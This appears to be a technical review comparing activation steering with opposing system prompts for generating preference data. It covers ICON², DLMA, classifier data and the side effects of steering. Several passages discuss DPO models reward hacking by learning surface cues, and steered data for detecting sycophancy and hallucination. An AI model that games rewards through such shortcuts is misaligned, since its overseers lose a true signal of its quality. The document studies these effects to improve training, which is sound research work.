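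In an example with one layer and two criteria, let the instruction's activation be $(2, 1)$, the honesty vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the helpfulness vector $(0.8, -0.6)$. The honesty score is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0$ and the helpfulness score is $1.6 - 0.6 = 1.0$, so the instruction is assigned to honesty. If the honesty vector's sign were reversed, the honesty score would be −2.0 and the instruction would be assigned to helpfulness.

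Scores for different criteria may not be comparable. Activations for different inputs usually share a large component, which the formula doesn't subtract. One criterion could therefore score highest on most instructions just because its vector points along that component. Chen and colleagues don't report how many instructions they assigned to each criterion, so we can't tell how much each of the four vectors contributed to the data.

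### Writing the two responses

The method adds the steering vector for the instruction's criterion at layers 10 to 20 for every token the model generates. The steering strength is 0.1 for the chosen response and −0.05 for the rejected one. The sign of the strength determines the label, so no judge compares the finished responses.

Chen and colleagues also tried steering layers 2 to 12 and 20 to 30. Steering the middle layers produced the best model after training at every strength they tested, and the responses it produced also had the highest reward scores.

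### Choosing the steering strengths

Chen and colleagues chose the strengths by generating responses to 20,000 instructions at several settings and scoring them with the reward model ArmoRM. The last column below is the share of pairs in which the response steered at +0.1 scored higher than the one steered at the negative strength.

| Size of strength | Mean reward, positive steering | Mean reward, negative steering | Pairs in the intended order |
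|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17.435 | 17.229 | 87.2% |
| 0.03 | 17.483 | 17.188 | 89.8% |
| 0.05 | 17.511 | 17.162 | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | 17.624 | 16.213 | 94.8% |
| 0.3 | 17.021 | 15.210 | 99.2% |
| 0.5 | 16.742 | 14.445 | 99.8% |

The positive strength was set to +0.1 because that gave the highest mean reward. The negative strength had to put more than 90% of pairs in the intended order while keeping the reward gap as small as possible, since a model can tell very different responses apart without learning subtle preferences. It was set to −0.05, the mildest setting above 90%.

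At these settings, ArmoRM disagreed with the label in 6.5% of pairs. If the same rate holds for the 98,000 training pairs, ArmoRM would prefer the rejected response in about 6,400 of them. Chen and colleagues don't describe removing such pairs. ArmoRM also judges overall quality, so even when it agrees with the label on a harmlessness pair, the two responses might differ mostly in something other than harmlessness. The 93.5% agreement does suggest that the vectors had the right signs, because a reversed vector for any criterion with many instructions would have put far more pairs in the wrong order.

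The table also shows that the mean reward doesn't change in proportion to steering strength. Raising the positive strength from 0.1 to 0.3 steered the model further toward "good" but lowered the mean reward below its value at 0.01. Changing the negative strength from −0.01 to −0.05 lowered the reward by only 0.067, while changing it from −0.05 to −0.1 lowered it by 0.949. Anyone who wants a reward gap of a certain size therefore has to find the right strength by trial and error.

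Chen and colleagues say that 100 instructions are enough for such a trial, which then takes less than one GPU hour, but their evidence contains an error. They drew 100 random samples of 100 pairs and report that the share of pairs in the intended order at −0.05 had a standard deviation of 0.0011. The share in a sample of 100 pairs can only change in steps of 0.01, so a standard deviation that small is impossible with their mean of 0.932. Random sampling would give about 0.025. With that much noise, a trial on 100 pairs would put −0.03 above the 90% threshold roughly four times in ten. The mean rewards at −0.03 and −0.05 are very close, so picking the wrong one might not matter much, but anyone who cares about the error rate would do better with a larger sample.

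### Results after training

Chen and colleagues trained each model with DPO on ICON² data and compared the result with four other ways of making the data:

- **Manual Collection** uses UltraFeedback, an existing dataset. GPT-4 supplied its preference labels, despite the name.
- **Sampling-Ranking** draws five responses and uses ArmoRM to choose the best and worst.
- **Self-Rewarding** has the model judge its own responses.
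- **Self-Refine** draws three responses and prompts the model to write an improved one, which becomes the chosen response. One of the original three, picked at random, is the rejected response.

The table gives win rates in percent. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo judges the trained model's answers to 805 prompts against its own, and the score here corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts and compares the trained model's answers with those of an early GPT-4. In the ICON² rows, "3H" means honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness.

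| Training data | Llama3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 5.59 | 2.7 | 9.95 | 3.8 |
| Manual Collection | 12.68 | 9.5 | 16.26 | 11.2 |
| Sampling-Ranking | 16.52 | 13.9 | 17.24 | 15.3 |
| Self-Rewarding | 16.02 | 13.5 | 16.46 | 14.7 |
| Self-Refine | 18.38 | 14.2 | 17.39 | 16.2 |
| ICON², general only | 16.07 | 13.4 | 17.24 | 14.9 |
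| ICON², 3H only | 18.63 | 14.5 | 19.13 | 15.6 |
| ICON², all four criteria | 23.22 | 16.4 | 20.00 | 17.0 |

ICON² with all four criteria scores highest in every column. Its lead over Self-Refine, the strongest alternative, ranges from 0.8 points for Qwen2 on Arena-Hard to 4.8 for Llama3 on AlpacaEval. The paper's abstract gives much larger average gains, of 13.89 and 13.45 points, because it compares ICON² with the models before DPO.

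Steering with the general criterion alone doesn't beat Sampling-Ranking. With Llama3, it scores 16.07 on AlpacaEval, against 16.52 for Sampling-Ranking, and with Qwen2 the two tie. ICON²'s advantage therefore depends on steering with several criteria, and possibly on matching them to instructions. Chen and colleagues didn't test assigning the same four criteria at random, which would have shown whether the matching matters.

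ICON² also led on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo marks answers to two-turn questions out of 10. Llama3 scored 7.38 on the first turn and 6.76 on the second using ICON² with all four criteria, compared with 7.10 and 6.56 using Self-Refine. Without the general criterion, its second-turn score was slightly higher, at 6.83.

These comparisons involve whole methods, including different instructions. A smaller experiment on Llama3 separates the two better. Chen and colleagues took 20,000 instructions from each of four sources, either at random or by keeping those with the highest scores under the ICON² filter. They then made responses by steering or by Sampling-Ranking. These are the AlpacaEval scores, again corrected for length:

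| Source of instructions | Steering, random | Steering, filtered | Sampling-Ranking, random | Sampling-Ranking, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 11.1 | 11.6 | 10.2 | 10.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 12.8 | 13.9 | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| Tulu V2 | 15.7 | 16.8 | 12.8 | 14.2 |
| Written by the model | 17.1 | 18.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 |

With the same instruction source and filter, steering beat Sampling-Ranking in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.9 points. This is better evidence for steered responses than the main results are. But the instruction source mattered more. With random selection, replacing Self-Instruct with the model's own instructions added 6.0 points to the steering result. The filter added 0.5 to 1.6 points.

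None of these results has error bars. Chen and colleagues explain in the paper's *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2025) that the judge model ran at temperature 0 and so introduced no randomness. But the trained models wrote their AlpacaEval answers at temperature 0.7, and repeating the data generation or training would also give a somewhat different model. The choice of 805 prompts adds an error of about 1.4 points to a win rate near 20%, if each prompt counts as a simple win or loss. The lead of 4.8 points is probably real, but the 0.25-point gap between ICON² with three criteria and Self-Refine is too small to show which is better. Steering won all eight smaller comparisons, which is more convincing than any one of those wins.

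ICON² also led Self-Refine by very little on two other models, scoring 11.43 to 11.06 on Qwen2.5 3B and 22.61 to 22.30 on Qwen2.5 14B. For these models, Chen and colleagues used 10,000 instructions, selected from 30,000, and steered roughly the middle third of the layers. The smaller datasets may explain part of why the leads were so small, but these results give little reason to expect other models to gain as much as Llama3 did.

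### What the method costs

ICON² saves computing time mainly because it generates two responses per instruction instead of five. The computing times below are for Llama3-8B. "Labelling" covers scoring or judging responses in the other methods, and making vectors and scoring instructions in ICON².

| Method | GPU hours for responses | GPU hours for labelling | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling-Ranking | 123.8 | 7.2 | $269.90 |
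| Self-Rewarding | 123.8 | 15.6 | $287.20 |
| Self-Refine | 75.4 | 26.3 | $209.50 |
| ICON² | 61.6 | 10.8 | $149.10 |

The abstract's saving of up to 48.1% is relative to Self-Rewarding, the most expensive alternative. The saving is about 29% compared with Self-Refine, which also trained better models.

Of the 10.8 labelling hours, 2.2 went to making the vectors and 8.6 to scoring instructions. Chen and colleagues say that the 8.6 hours covered 100,000 instructions, but the filter has to score all one million. At the same rate, this would take 86 hours and bring the total cost to about $309, more than any of the other methods. They may have misreported the number of instructions. Someone who wants only the steered pairs could skip the filter and assign criteria to a smaller set of instructions, which would lower the AlpacaEval score by about a point.

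### Later work

Few researchers seem to have used steering to make preference pairs. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) also have a model produce all its own preference data, but their model writes prompts and responses while playing different personas and then judges the responses itself.

The closest later work is *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), which uses steering to write training examples for models that detect unsafe text. It covers four concepts, four ways of making steering vectors, two models and ten steering strengths, giving 320 datasets. A judge model rates how strongly each response shows the concept, and ArmoRM rates its coherence separately. The researchers also measure how varied the responses are, and track their length in case a detector learns to recognise length instead of the concept.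 Makers of preference pairs could use the same checks, which cover more than the single overall reward Chen and colleagues used to choose their strengths.

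## What happened when the two methods were compared directly?

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods in an appendix to the ICON² paper. They trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B with DPO on either pairs written under opposing system prompts or steered pairs, then compared reward accuracy during training and AlpacaEval scores afterwards. The models trained on prompted pairs learned to rank them almost perfectly but hardly improved at answering questions.

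### Reward accuracy and test scores

The first table gives reward accuracy at five points in training.

| Model and data | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 300 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, opposing prompts | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Llama3, steering | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2, opposing prompts | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2, steering | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

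Each training step used 128 pairs. The models ranked 97% or 98% of prompted pairs correctly after training on 12,800 of them, but still only 85% or 86% of steered pairs after training on 76,800. Training made a single pass through the data, so the models could not have memorised individual pairs. They told the prompted responses apart by some difference that also held for thousands of instructions they had not yet seen.

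The second table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 in percent, with and without the correction for length.

| Training data | Llama3, corrected | Llama3, raw | Qwen2, corrected | Qwen2, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 5.59 | 3.11 | 9.95 | 4.53 |
| Opposing prompts | 5.90 | 3.60 | 9.75 | 5.84 |
| Steering | 16.07 | 10.12 | 17.24 | 11.74 |

With 805 test prompts, the sampling error on win rates of this size is about one point. The prompted models' corrected scores are therefore indistinguishable from those before DPO. Steering's lead of 10.2 points on Llama3 and 7.5 on Qwen2 is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of test prompts.

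The steered scores are identical to those of ICON² with the general criterion alone, so the comparison evidently used that version rather than the stronger one with four criteria. It's less clear which opposing prompts the comparison used. The appendix illustrates the method with "You are a helpful assistant" and "You are an unhelpful assistant", but the long general prompts would be the natural ones to compare with the general vector.

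### Did the models learn surface cues?

Chen and colleagues think the models relied on superficial differences between the chosen and rejected responses. A prompt asking for helpfulness might fill the chosen responses with phrases like "I'm happy to help!", while the opposite prompt might make the rejected ones curt. DPO would then reward the model for recognising these differences, and the model would learn little about what makes an answer good. The researchers call this reward hacking and consider a rapid rise in reward accuracy toward 100% a common symptom.

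This is plausible. RLCD's early prompts, which often mentioned politeness, produced a model that opened most replies with thanks or apologies. And a model that ranks 99% of pairs correctly without getting better at answering has learned a distinction of little use. But Chen and colleagues don't report looking for the cues, which they could have done in minutes by comparing the lengths of chosen and rejected responses or counting polite phrases.

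Reward accuracy can't show which method controls the difference better, because it rises for any pairs that are easy to tell apart, even if they differ in something as important as truthfulness.

The prompted pairs wouldn't need to be dramatically easier than the steered ones to raise reward accuracy from 0.86 to 0.99. If the margins in each dataset follow a bell curve, an accuracy of 0.86 means that the average margin is 1.08 standard deviations above zero, and 0.99 means that it is 2.33 standard deviations above zero. The average margin, relative to the spread, would only have to be slightly more than double.

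Other researchers view high reward accuracy favorably. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a modified form of DPO reached 73.6% on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, and presents this as a sign that the model had become better at recognizing subtle differences. That interpretation makes sense for pairs labeled by a judge, since no prompt marked one side of every pair, but it is riskier when the way a response was written also determines its label.

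A better test for shortcuts is to break the link between the cue and the right answer after training. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, each with a cue pointing to the correct option, then tested it on 300 questions with misleading cues. The model trained at $\beta = 0.05$ followed the cue 80.9% of the time. The model trained at $\beta = 0.1$, the value Chen and colleagues used, followed it 61.9% of the time, but it also favoured the letter A when there was no cue.

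DPO can therefore make a model depend on a reliable cue even when every label is correct. The percentages from that experiment don't apply to prompted pairs, because its cue was in the question, whereas opposing prompts would leave cues in the responses. An equivalent test for ICON² would use pairs where the worse answer is more polite. If the model trained on prompted pairs still preferred the polite answers, that would be good evidence that it had learned a shortcut.

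### The two methods were not equally strong

Chen and colleagues chose a steering strength that kept the responses in each pair close together, so that the pairs would not be too easy. They describe no similar tuning for the prompts they compared with steering, so those prompts may have pushed the responses as far apart as they could.

Their own results suggest that too much contrast also harms steering. They report average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, including MMLU and GSM8k, for different strengths:

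| Negative strength | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| −0.01 | 75.4 |
| −0.03 | 76.3 |
| −0.05 | 76.9 |
| −0.1 | 74.8 |
| −0.3 | 71.5 |
| −0.5 | 68.8 |

The description of this test is brief, but the scores for a positive strength of 0.1 and a negative strength of −0.05 are identical to three decimal places. This suggests that both entries describe one model trained on the chosen pair of settings, and that the other entries vary one strength at a time. If so, making the rejected responses much worse lowered the score by about eight points, without any opposing prompts during generation. Prompted pairs with a similarly large contrast could have failed for the same reason.

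Prompted pairs can also teach little even without a surface cue. The negative general prompt describes a "bad, disrespectful and dishonest assistant" and tells it to share false information when necessary. An ordinary chat model rarely writes like that unprompted, so DPO can widen the margin by making such responses even less likely while barely changing the model's usual answers. Responses steered at −0.05 are probably much closer to what the model would write anyway. Their mean reward was only slightly lower than that of responses with almost no steering. Learning to avoid slightly worse versions of its normal answers seems more useful to a model than learning to avoid answers it rarely gives.

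The quality of the chosen responses could matter too. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), it affects the trained model more than the quality of the rejected responses does. Chen and colleagues give no reward scores for the chosen or rejected responses in the prompted pairs.

### The steering vectors came from prompts

The methods also overlap more than the comparison suggests, because ICON² gets its steering vectors from opposing prompts. If the positive prompt makes the model more polite on nearly every instruction, the difference in activations will probably include politeness, and steering along that difference will add some politeness to the chosen response. The general prompts make this likely because they reverse many traits at once.

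Steering discards part of what a prompt does. While writing under a prompt, the model can refer back to every word of it, including specific guidance such as how to handle a question that makes no sense. A steering vector keeps only one direction per layer and applies the same shift to every instruction. This could remove some cues, or it could keep them all but weaken them. The lower reward accuracy is consistent with either.

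Chen and colleagues also claim in this appendix that steering gives finer control. They show that changing the steering strength changes the gap in overall reward, but they do not measure any individual attribute of the pairs, such as honesty, tone or length, so they do not show that steering changes the target attribute with fewer side effects.

### Opposing prompts have worked elsewhere

Opposing prompts can produce useful pairs, as they did in RLCD. GPT-4 preferred the model that Yang and colleagues trained on data from a 7B model to the original LLaMA-7B in 90.7% of comparisons on helpfulness and 82.8% on harmlessness. RLCD used a separate preference model and reinforcement learning rather than DPO, so DPO might be why prompted pairs fail in other cases.

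*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence against this. Its method, DLMA, makes pairs with opposing prompts and trains on them with a modified form of DPO. For harmlessness, the positive prompt describes the model as following strict ethical guidelines, while the negative prompt describes it only as able to generate any kind of content.

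DLMA also uses the two prompts to estimate how much the responses differ. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the positive and negative prompts, $x$ is the instruction, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected responses, the estimate is

$$
R = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid p_+,x)}{\pi(y_w\mid p_-,x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid p_+,x)}{\pi(y_l\mid p_-,x)}
$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a response. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response is 12 higher under the positive prompt than under the negative one, and that of the rejected response is 7 lower. Then $R = 12 - (-7) = 19$. The training loss subtracts a scaled and capped version of $R$ from the DPO margin, so the model has to reach a larger margin on pairs that seem to differ more.

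GPT-4 judged the trained 7B model against several alternatives on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety prompts. The figures are percentages.

| DLMA compared with | DLMA wins | DLMA loses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B before preference training | 55 | 8 | 37 |
| RLCD | 43 | 25 | 32 |
| DLMA with both responses sampled from the same prompt | 53 | 24 | 23 |
| DLMA without the estimate $R$ | 30 | 17 | 53 |
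| DLMA with reinforcement learning instead of DPO | 42 | 15 | 43 |

The version without $R$ is the closest to what Chen and colleagues tried. Liu and colleagues didn't compare it directly with the starting model, but it probably improved a good deal, since it tied with full DLMA more than half the time and full DLMA was far better than the starting model. In their experiments, opposing prompts also beat sampling from the same prompt, and they got gains of similar size over the starting models with Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B. DPO alone is therefore unlikely to explain the ICON² result.

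The three experiments differ in several other ways:

| | RLCD | DLMA | Prompted pairs in the ICON² test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Contrasting words or short phrases beside the assistant's name | Sentences that impose or lift ethical limits (for harmlessness) | Opposing system prompts, probably the long general ones |
| Starting model | LLaMA-7B, pretrained only | Llama2-7B and 13B, tuned on Alpaca | Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, tuned on UltraChat |
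| Training | Preference model, then reinforcement learning | DPO with an estimated gap for each pair | Standard DPO |
| Main test | The attribute named in the prompts, judged against other small models | The same | General instruction-following, judged against GPT-4 Turbo |

The prompts seem a likely cause. DLMA's negative prompt for harmlessness allows bad behaviour but doesn't require it, and Liu and colleagues point out that the rejected response only has to be less safe than the chosen one. Many of their pairs were close or wrongly ordered, which would make them hard to separate by one obvious cue. GPT-4 preferred the response to the positive prompt only 35% of the time when $R$ was between 0 and 10, compared with 80% when $R$ was above 30.

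The starting model could also matter, since a pretrained LLaMA-7B had far more to gain from learning basic helpfulness than a model already tuned on conversations. The training settings could matter too, since Yang and colleagues tuned the length of reinforcement learning and the penalty for drifting from the original model, while Chen and colleagues report a single DPO configuration. No one has varied these factors one at a time.

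Developers have also kept using prompts to make preference pairs for DPO. The *Index SLM Technical Report* pairs a prompted refusal with an ordinary response for its safety data and trains for one pass at $\beta = 0.1$, the same settings Chen and colleagues used. The report gives no scores for this choice, so it shows only that a developer found the approach good enough to adopt.

### Steered and prompted data for safety classifiers

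The most thorough comparison of steering and prompting as ways to make training data comes from a related problem. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues generated data to train classifiers that detect bad responses, for which real examples are scarce. Each training example is a single response with a yes-or-no label rather than a preference pair, and the classifier is not trained to generate text. The study is still relevant because it tests whether text made by each method teaches a model the intended concept.

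It covers four concepts:

- **Unfaithfulness** means that an answer contradicts a supplied document or adds claims that the document doesn't support.
- **Toxicity** includes abusive, biased and threatening language.
- **Hallucination** means stating false or invented facts.
- **Sycophancy** means agreeing with the user regardless of whether the user is right.

For each concept, the researchers computed steering vectors in four ways from 128 bad and 128 acceptable examples in existing datasets. The first was CAA, and the second rescaled the CAA vector to length 1. The third trained a logistic regression classifier on the activations and used its weights as the direction. The fourth used recursive feature machines, which repeatedly refit a predictor to find the directions that most affect its predictions. These vectors came from labelled responses, so unlike those in ICON², they could not inherit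 the side effects of opposing prompts.

#### Diversity and length

Deshpande and colleagues first measured how the responses of two models, OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-32B, changed with steering strength. Stronger steering made the target concept more evident and the text less coherent, as earlier work had found. It also made the responses more alike.

They measured the diversity of each set of responses by compressing it with a standard algorithm, which shrinks repetitive text more than varied text. This measure of diversity fell as steering strength rose in seven of the eight combinations of concept and model, with correlations as low as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the smaller model, where the correlation was +0.73. The variety of vocabulary within a single response usually fell too, but less. Someone making preference pairs could therefore read a few steered responses, find each one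 acceptable, and miss how similar they are as a set.

Responses also changed in length as strength increased, mostly getting shorter with the 7B model and usually getting longer with the 32B model. With CAA vectors for hallucination, the correlation between strength and length was −0.79 for the 7B model and +0.58 for the 32B model.

This weakens the case that surface cues are mainly a problem for prompts. With a trend like this, steering the chosen and rejected responses in opposite directions could make one of them consistently longer. The steering strengths in ICON² may be too small to have much of this effect, and they aren't comparable with those in the other study because the vectors have different magnitudes. But Chen and colleagues don't report the lengths of their responses, so their steered pairs might also contain this cue.

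#### Which data trained better classifiers?

The researchers then replaced the bad examples in the original training data with steered ones and fine-tuned Mistral-7B as a classifier. They generated the steered examples with only the 7B OLMo model because it had given better results than the 32B model. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on the original examples and on examples generated by prompting for the bad behaviour.

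The classifier was trained on steered bad examples and ordinary good ones, so it could have learned to detect steering instead of the concept. A classifier that did so would fail the test, because all the test responses were unsteered. The ICON² comparison had no such check.

The table gives AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen bad response above a randomly chosen acceptable one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

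| Concept | Original data | Prompted data | Best steered data | Steered settings that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

The best steered data beat prompted data on three of the four concepts, but most steering settings did not. In the main sweep, which steered every layer, 29 of 112 settings beat prompting. In a smaller test on unfaithfulness, which steered one layer at a time, Deshpande and colleagues count 12 wins in 24 settings, bringing the total to 41 of 136 (30%). Their detailed results show only 11 wins in the smaller test, which would lower the total to 40.

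They also describe steering one layer as about as reliable as steering every layer. Their detailed results don't support this for the rescaled CAA vector, the method they tested. Steering every layer with it beat prompting on unfaithfulness at all seven strengths.

Counting only the best setting favours steering, which had 28 chances per concept. The researchers revised the prompts over four to six rounds but trained only one prompted classifier per concept. Someone choosing a steering setting in practice can't consult the test results and would probably pick the one with the highest validation score. For hallucination, that setting scores 0.988 on the test, just below prompting. Steering would then win on two concepts, sycophancy and unfaithfulness, instead of three.

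The two methods also differed in how long responses could be. The prompts limited sycophantic and toxic responses to two sentences, hallucinated ones to five and unfaithful ones to about three, while steered responses had no sentence limit and could run to 256 tokens. A classifier trained on prompted data might have learned to associate bad behaviour with brevity, so some of steering's advantage could come from the limits in the prompts.

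#### More of the concept was not better

In the main sweep, settings that made the target concept more obvious tended to produce worse classifiers. The correlation between the judge's score for the concept and AUROC ranged from −0.41 for sycophancy to −0.79 for toxicity. Raising the steering strength until the concept was unmistakable would usually have made the data worse.

Deshpande and colleagues suggest choosing settings by the harmonic mean of the concept, coherence and diversity scores, which is low when any one score is low. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the harmonic mean is about 0.25, while the ordinary average is 0.63. The harmonic mean correlated positively with AUROC for every concept, but the correlation never exceeded 0.49 in the main sweep. It reached 0.62 to 0.65 in the one-layer test. These correlations make the measure useful for discarding bad settings, but not precise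 enough to find the best one.

Steering can be more dependable when it supplements a good prompt than when it replaces one. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) covers training data for languages with little existing text. When the prompt already contained examples, steering early layers with a vector for quality improved the models trained on the data in 97.7% of cases, compared with 81.8% for middle layers and 86.4% for late ones. The gains were smaller than with prompts that contained no examples, presumably because the examples had already provided some of the improvement.

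### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Neither direct comparison gave the two methods the same amount of the target attribute to work with. An experiment that did would need only modest resources:

1. Choose one target attribute that can be scored reliably, such as formality, and one set of instructions.
2. Write pairs in three ways with the same model: with opposing prompts, by steering with a vector from those prompts, and by steering with a vector from labelled examples. Use several wordings and several strengths.
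3. Score both responses in every pair for the target attribute. Keep instructions for which all three methods produced a similar difference, for example between 0.15 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Measure everything else that could distinguish the responses, including length, reading difficulty, politeness, refusals, stock phrases, coherence and diversity.
5. Train the same model on each dataset with the same DPO settings. Record reward accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs and on pairs in which the usual side effects point the wrong way. Then measure the target attribute and the side effects in the trained models' answers.

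If the prompted pairs in the ICON² test failed because their contrast was too large, the three datasets should now produce similar reward accuracy and similar models. If prompts leave more surface cues, the prompted pairs should still differ more in other attributes, and the model trained on them should do worse when those cues are reversed. If steering gets its cues from prompts, only the vector made from opposing prompts should reproduce these side effects, not the one made from labelled examples.

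## What else changes when a representation is changed?

Steering a model toward formality usually changes other behaviours too, even when the goal is to change only formality. The examples used to make the steering vector may differ in more than formality, the model may represent formality and other properties along overlapping directions, and later layers may turn the added vector into something else.

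### Why one vector changes several behaviours

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a typical pair of prompts for making a formality vector. One is "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" and the other is "Text a friend about how the quarter went." These prompts also differ in audience and medium, and probably in how long and detailed the answers should be. Averaging over many pairs cancels differences that vary at random, but any difference that recurs in every pair remains in the vector.

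Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested an extreme case. They made steering vectors for ten concepts, first from examples with a natural mix of topics and then from examples drawn about 90% from one group of topics. The vector from the skewed examples had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction for that topic, so it pointed mostly at the topic. The steering score, which combines concept expression, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed examples. When the researchers filtered out directions along which examples of other concepts also varied, the vector's similarity to the topic fell to 0.071 and its score rose to 0.543. Better construction can therefore remove much of this kind of side effect.

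A simpler precaution is to have both examples answer the same instruction, as Yang and colleagues did in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* This doesn't help when the examples mix two traits. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), some examples written to show one trait, either warmth or sycophancy, showed both. Removing the overlap between the two vectors made the traits easier to tell apart, but there were still almost no examples that were warm without being sycophantic. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues found components related to rejecting requests inside a vector for unsafe responses.

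Clean examples would still leave the problem of shared directions. Let $f$ be the direction for some property other than the target attribute, scaled to length 1. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation $h$ changes the component along $f$ by

$$
f\cdot(h+\alpha v) - f\cdot h = \alpha\, f\cdot v
$$

This is zero only if $f$ is at right angles to $v$. With the earlier values $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\alpha = 2$, a property along $(0.8, -0.6)$ doesn't change, but a property along $(1, 0)$ rises by 1.2. A space with 4,000 dimensions can hold at most 4,000 directions at right angles to each other, and many researchers think that models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, an idea known as superposition.

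*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures the total disturbance by averaging the square of this change over all the other properties. Directions for different properties often cluster, so pushing a representation toward a cluster changes many properties together. In the paper's tests on Qwen2.5-14B, benchmark accuracy fell steadily as the disturbance grew.

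However, the angle between directions doesn't determine how large a side effect will be. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) removed the directions for one behaviour from the activations and measured the effect on other behaviours. Some behaviours with a large overlap barely affected each other, while some with little overlap affected each other strongly. Effects were usually larger when the removed directions were close to those behind the model's final decision, such as whether to refuse.

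Training can also link behaviours that have no obvious connection. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained a model on documents about fictitious characters with two habits each, such as a love of owls and a love of acacia trees. They then used system prompts to request only the first habit. The second appeared in 45% to 56% of responses, depending on the character, compared with none when the model hadn't been trained on the documents. Activation steering brought out the second habit too. Because the model learns this kind of link in training, someone making preference pairs can't avoid it by switching between prompting and steering.

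According to *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), a change to the residual stream alters several computations at once, including which earlier tokens the model attends to and what information it takes from them. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied vectors trained to improve reasoning and found that a vector produced a nearly uniform shift at the next layer, with cosine similarities of at least 0.8. The shifts became less alike in later layers, though similarities stayed above 0.3. *ORBIT* (2026) shows that the vectors for two attributes can point in similar directions at one layer and in opposing directions at another, so steering at a different layer doesn't necessarily help.

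### A map of side effects for 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues measured these effects most systematically. They studied 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, covering general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety.

For each behaviour, they averaged the activation differences over about 50 pairs of prompts, then steered the model on 96 test prompts. These included ambiguous requests, coding problems and angry customer messages, because a behaviour such as empathy can only change where there is some reason to show it. They drew four responses to each prompt at each of five steering strengths, which came to about 128,000 responses per model. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

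The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. To fill in the entry for steered behaviour $i$ and measured behaviour $j$, the researchers first fit a straight line to the scores for each prompt. The slope of that line is

$$
g = \frac{\sum_k (\alpha_k-\bar\alpha)\, s_k}{\sum_k (\alpha_k-\bar\alpha)^2}
$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the steering strength for response $k$, $s_k$ is the judge's score for behaviour $j$ in that response, and $\bar\alpha$ is the average strength. The sums run over the 20 responses to a prompt. The average slope over all prompts is the matrix entry $M_{ij}$. Multiplying it by a width $w_i$ gives $\Delta_{ij}$, the estimated change in score over the whole range of strengths. The width is the distance from the lowest strength to the highest, which the researchers set as far apart as they could without the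 text degenerating.

Suppose the strengths are −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the average scores for initiative are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.6. The slope is $0.015/0.001 = 15$ and the width is 0.04, so $\Delta$ is 0.6.

Because the strengths run from negative to positive, $\Delta$ estimates how much the two responses in a preference pair would differ in behaviour $j$ if the maker steered one as far as possible toward behaviour $i$ and the other as far as possible away from it.

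Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the entries showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 of the 66 possible for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors moved scores by only about 0.007 points in a small control test, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The experiment could not reliably detect changes below about 0.1 points, so the other entries may also have small side effects.

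Some behaviours had a much wider influence than others. On Gemma-3-4B, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for detection of harmful intent changed 9. These are some of the largest side effects on that model:

| Steered behaviour | Behaviour that also changed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the policy behind a refusal | Initiative (unrequested suggestions) | +1.09 |
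| Working toward a solution in customer support | Giving examples | +1.04 |
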